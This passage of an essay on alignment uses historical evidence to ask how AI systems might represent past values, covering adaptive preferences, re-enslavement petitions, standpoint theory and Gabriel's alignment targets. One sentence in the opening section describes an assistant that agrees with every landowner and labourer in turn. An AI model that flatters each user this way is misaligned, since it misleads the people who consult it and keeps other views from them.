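A researcher can also report the disagreement instead of averaging it, for example by publishing that 80% of landowners, 50% of tradespeople and 20% of labourers held a view, along with their reasons. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways for an AI system to do something similar. An Overton-pluralistic system gives the whole range of reasonable answers, a steerable one adopts whichever perspective the user asks for, and a distributional one gives answers in the same proportions as a target population.

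For a historian, the map seems the best default. Readers who know the size of each class can calculate the other figures from the map, but they can't recover the map from 30.5%. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable or which population to match. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that covering the range of views is not enough for an assistant that people consult. An assistant that agreed with every landowner and every labourer in turn could match the district's proportions perfectly without anyone ever hearing the other side.

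The remaining target is what people would value on reflection. John Newton, a deeply religious slave-ship captain, had no moral scruples about the trade. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. Many people would say the older Newton's view was the better guide to his values.

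But most people's second thoughts are not on record. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that correcting people's preferences for ignorance or bad reasoning goes beyond what anyone has observed. He adds that, on David Hume's view of reason, a well-informed and perfectly logical person could still want to hurt others. If half of the district's 140 approving labourers would have changed their minds after visiting an estate where nobody bowed, approval would fall to 23.5%. The letters don't show how many would have changed their minds, so the researcher would have to assume a figure.

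### When people value what oppression leaves them

The best-known reason for looking past people's stated values is that people may have adapted to oppression. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides he does not want them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Elster holds that this change is unconscious and spares the fox the discomfort of wanting something he cannot have.

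In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to lifelong deprivation. He argued, roughly, that people who have always been poor or subordinate may not know that change is possible, and that lowering their hopes protects them from constant disappointment. A measure based on happiness or satisfied desires will therefore make them look better off than they are. They are still hungry or overworked, so in his view we should also ask what they are able to do and be. One of his examples is being able to appear in public without shame, which a labourer might lose by having to bow.

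Sen also shows how a researcher could find deprivation that nobody complained of. Observers had often reported that a typical woman in rural India, when asked about her own welfare, would answer in terms of her family's. But women were dying in unusual numbers. Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's average. Interviews could not have revealed this, partly because the women most affected had died.

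Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, concludes that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She discusses Vasanti, an Indian woman whose husband beat her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also something women had to put up with.

If Sen and Nussbaum are right, even the complete set of letters could understate what the labourers would have wanted if they had been free. Ending the evictions, as the landlord's heir did, might not reveal those wants either, because tenants who had grown up believing that labourers should bow might keep bowing for the rest of their lives.

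### The risk of silencing people again

A researcher who discounts the 140 approving letters, assuming the labourers knew no better, overrules people whom the archive had already left out. The philosopher Uma Narayan warned against treating women who live with restrictive customs as "dupes of patriarchy". She described the Pirzadi, a community of Sufi women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. The women acknowledged that this limited their education and movement, but they also valued the modesty it signified and the standing it gave them among other Muslim women.

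Khader (2020), in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, objects to a familiar kind of story about women in poorer countries, such as one she quotes that describes girls in Vietnam as unable to imagine expressing their own opinions. She argues that a theory of autonomy has to recognise both that oppressed people face pressure to absorb the norms that oppress them and that they negotiate and resist.

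Khader still thinks that adaptive preferences exist. Her 2011 book defines them as preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that people might give up after examining them and experiencing something better. As the philosopher Ann Cudd explains in her review, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make:

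- They treat the best of a bad set of options as what the person wants most.
- They overlook a forced trade-off. A woman who risks HIV rather than refuse her husband may be protecting her income and physical safety.
- They mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

Cudd finds the list illuminating but disagrees with part of the theory. Khader argues that calling these preferences non-autonomous would lead to disrespectful policies. Cudd replies that bad policy consequences can't show that the preferences are autonomous. She also asks why anyone should call a preference adaptive if the only problem is the set of options.

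Khader's remedy is for outsiders to discuss with the people concerned what a good life would be for them. This is a sensible safeguard for an aid worker, but a historian can't use it, because a labourer who died in 1800 can't correct a researcher who has misread him.

### Free people who asked to be enslaved

Petitions from the American South are a hard test for both sides. An 1806 Virginia law required people freed from slavery to leave the state within twelve months, even if their families remained enslaved there. In 1856, according to the Virginia Open Data Portal's *Petitions for Re-enslavement*, the state began allowing free Black people who wanted to stay to petition for re-enslavement.

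*Nominal slavery, free people of colour, and enslavement requests* (West, 2020) discusses the 1861 petition of Walker Fitch, a free labourer in his early twenties, to become the property of Michael Harman. The petition describes Fitch as "weary of freedom". Someone who took it literally would record that he valued slavery. A researcher who knew the theory of adaptive preferences might agree, and add that he had come to value it because of oppression.

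Neither reading fits the circumstances well. Harman owned Fitch's wife and children, and Fitch already worked for him. West thinks Fitch may have been willing to give up his legal freedom to live with his family while doing much the same work. She also notes that the whole petition is in Harman's handwriting, which raises the suspicion that Harman simply wanted an unpaid worker.

Other petitioners gave similar reasons. The Digital Library on American Slavery summarises an 1860 petition in which Emmarilla Jeffries asked Mississippi to let her and her children become the slaves of E. W. Ward. Her husband and sister were enslaved, and the state was about to pass a law expelling free Black people. The Root's *Some Did Choose to Return to Slavery* reports that Percy Ann Martin of North Carolina said she was attached to her enslaved husband.

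West found only 143 such petitions in a region with about 250,000 free Black people. Her count is probably incomplete, and many free people had no need to petition, so the number is weak evidence of how the rest felt. But people close to such cases did not all agree. A formerly enslaved man in Tennessee told an interviewer about Wyatt, a free man who gave himself to a slaveholder so he could marry a woman named Carrie. The speaker thought Wyatt was crazy and said he himself would have gone away and sent for her later.

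The misreading of Fitch is exactly the first mistake Khader describes. His petition shows at most that he preferred slavery with his family to freedom without them. To show that his preference was adaptive, a historian would need some sign that he would have chosen slavery even if he and his family could have been free together.

A historian can take Fitch seriously without believing the petition. The historian has good reason to discount "weary of freedom," because Harman wrote the words and the law had restricted the alternatives. It would be much less safe to discount them on the grounds that no sensible person could think such a thing, since one could reverse any unwelcome opinion that way.

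The same standard should apply to the powerful. Landowners who grew up with people bowing to them have also adapted to their circumstances, and 80% of them approved. A researcher who corrects for upbringing only in the labourers' letters assumes that wealth doesn't distort people's judgement.

### Would the missing majority have been kinder?

A more representative record is not always more humane, though people often hope it will be. In the running example it probably would be, because the labourers objected to a norm that humiliated them. But suppose the letters also discussed driving out families accused of witchcraft, and that 30% of landowners, 50% of tradespeople and 80% of labourers approved. Among the 50 authors whose texts survive in the usual way, 17 would approve, or 34%. The true figure would be 700 out of 1,000, or 70%, so correcting the record would make the estimate more accurate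 but the values in it crueller.

Slavery is the most serious historical example. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown says that people questioned slavery in many civilisations, and enslaved people sometimes attacked it, but that no lasting or successful moral campaign against it appeared until the British abolitionist movement of the 1700s. A mass campaign would probably have left traces, so this suggests that wherever a disapproving majority existed, its disapproval was rarely strong or organised enough to end the practice. It doesn't prove that most people approved, because the private disapproval of people who could not write would have left no trace.

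Public opinion could also change quickly. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how petitions from all over Britain flooded Parliament and a boycott of slave-grown sugar brought together people of different classes and religions. A fair sample of British opinion taken a generation earlier would have missed this change, even if it had included every labourer.

A complete record also does not correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares. If a whole village believes in witches, asking everyone there will not reveal that the accused are innocent.

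### What people learned by bearing the costs

Standpoint theory offers a better argument for seeking out people missing from the text. It holds that oppressed people tend to understand oppression better than those who benefit from it. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) gives three reasons: oppressed people have more informative experience of oppression, they have more to gain from understanding it, and they know others who have been through it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the idea to Hegel and Marx, and describes a "double vision" that can come from living at the margins of society. For example, a maid may have to learn how both her employers and the other servants think, while her employers can ignore the servants' point of view.

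Tilton (2024) points out in *That's Above My Paygrade* that the theory's defenders reject the claim that people automatically know better because of their social position. That claim could not explain why some marginalised people sincerely accept the ideas that oppress them.

Oppression can sharpen people's judgement, as this theory holds, and also distort it, as the argument about adaptive preferences holds. Vasanti's case shows how both can be true. She knew that the beatings were painful and bad, and she could describe them better than any outsider, but her belief that women had to put up with them may have been adaptive. A researcher can therefore give great weight to what people report about the effects of a practice without treating their verdict on it as final.

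Standpoint theory also points to a different group from the missing majority. The accused families knew most about the witchcraft accusations, and they might have been five people out of 1,000. About one American in eight was enslaved in 1860, so a representative sample would have contained seven free people for every enslaved one. Someone who wants to know what slavery did to people should look for the testimony of the enslaved, whatever their share of the population.

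### Describing values and obeying them

Knowing what people valued doesn't settle whether an AI system should act on those values. Gabriel distinguishes six things designers could align a system with. The table shows what the district's complete letters could contribute to each.

| Possible target | What the letters could contribute |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Nothing, because the dead don't give any |
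| Expressed intentions | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Revealed preferences, meaning what people's behaviour shows they prefer | Reports of what people did, if the researcher knows what pressure they were under |
| Informed preferences | A starting point, to which the researcher must add a guess about reflection |
| Interests or well-being | Evidence of hunger, illness and eviction |
| Values, meaning what a person or society thinks morally ought to happen | What each person thought was right, with no rule for choosing between them |

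Gabriel favours principles that draw on several of these, but he denies that designers can find such principles simply by studying what people do or believe, because people can be mistaken. He writes that alignment "cannot be solved by inference from large bodies of human-generated data by itself". This applies to a corrected corpus as much as to a skewed one. A perfect version of ProgressGym's thirteenth-century model would reproduce the views people then held about heretics, but that would not be a reason for a system to act on those views.

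*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticises Gabriel's definition of values as too vague to put into practice. It proposes looking for the criteria people use to choose, excluding those that are only a means to something else. A labourer might take off his hat to the squire only to keep his cottage, whereas one who thinks everyone deserves courtesy would presumably take it off to a ploughman too. This distinction improves the measurement, but a more exact account of the labourer's values doesn't give them authority over anyone else.

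Gabriel instead proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. He considers three ways to find them: identifying existing agreement, for example on human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own position in society; and combining views through voting or discussion. The second comes from the philosopher John Rawls, and it affects which historical evidence is relevant. Someone who might turn out to be either a landowner or a labourer needs to know what happened to the labourers who refused to defer, rather than that 20% of labourers approved of deference.

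Existing agreement can itself be biased toward elites. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 sets of AI principles in which private industry produced the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were under-represented.

More recent work often abandons the idea of a single target. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes approaches in which different stakeholders set their own targets. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) warns that developers may call combining everyone's feedback democratic even when the result smooths away legitimate differences. It argues that developers could preserve these differences, but that commercial pressure favours a single consistent product.

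Some decisions need a single answer, such as what a system must always refuse to do. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) therefore separates representing different values from justifying a binding rule. For binding rules, it asks whether the affected communities have a say in what developers measure, how they combine disagreements and when a rule is justified. The values of past people can be represented, but past people can't take part in the procedure or object to its result. It seems right to use their testimony as evidence of what practices did to people, and to leave the decision to living people, who will be subject to the rule.

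### Consent and the dead

The dead may still have claims about how others use their words, but the law often gives them little protection. According to *The INTEGRITY guidelines*, which concern research on organ donation, US regulations on human research don't cover the dead, and philosophers disagree about whether dead people have interests.

The main difficulty is saying who is harmed when the person no longer exists. *Contextual Exceptionalism After Death*, an article on health records, reviews several answers. Some philosophers say that relatives or the wider community take over the dead person's interests. Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher argued that the victim is the person as they were when alive, whose interest in privacy was later violated. On that view, someone could wrong Susan Hamlin today by misusing an interview that she did not know Jessie Butler was recording.

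Whether to respect a dead person's wishes about their own papers is a different question from whether to satisfy their wishes about everyone else. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen examines the second question for people who judge actions by how well they satisfy preferences, and finds that each of the main positions creates new problems. If past preferences count fully, the wishes of generations of dead landowners that tenants bow could outweigh the wishes of the living tenants, whereas giving past preferences no weight implies that breaking a promise made to a dying friend does not wrong her.

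A researcher who respects a writer's wish for privacy loses the least information when the record is full. If the writer of one of the 1,000 letters in the wall had asked for it to be burned, leaving it out would change the estimate by less than a tenth of a point. But if it were the only letter by a labourer ever found, leaving it out would remove the only first-hand account of what any of the 700 thought.
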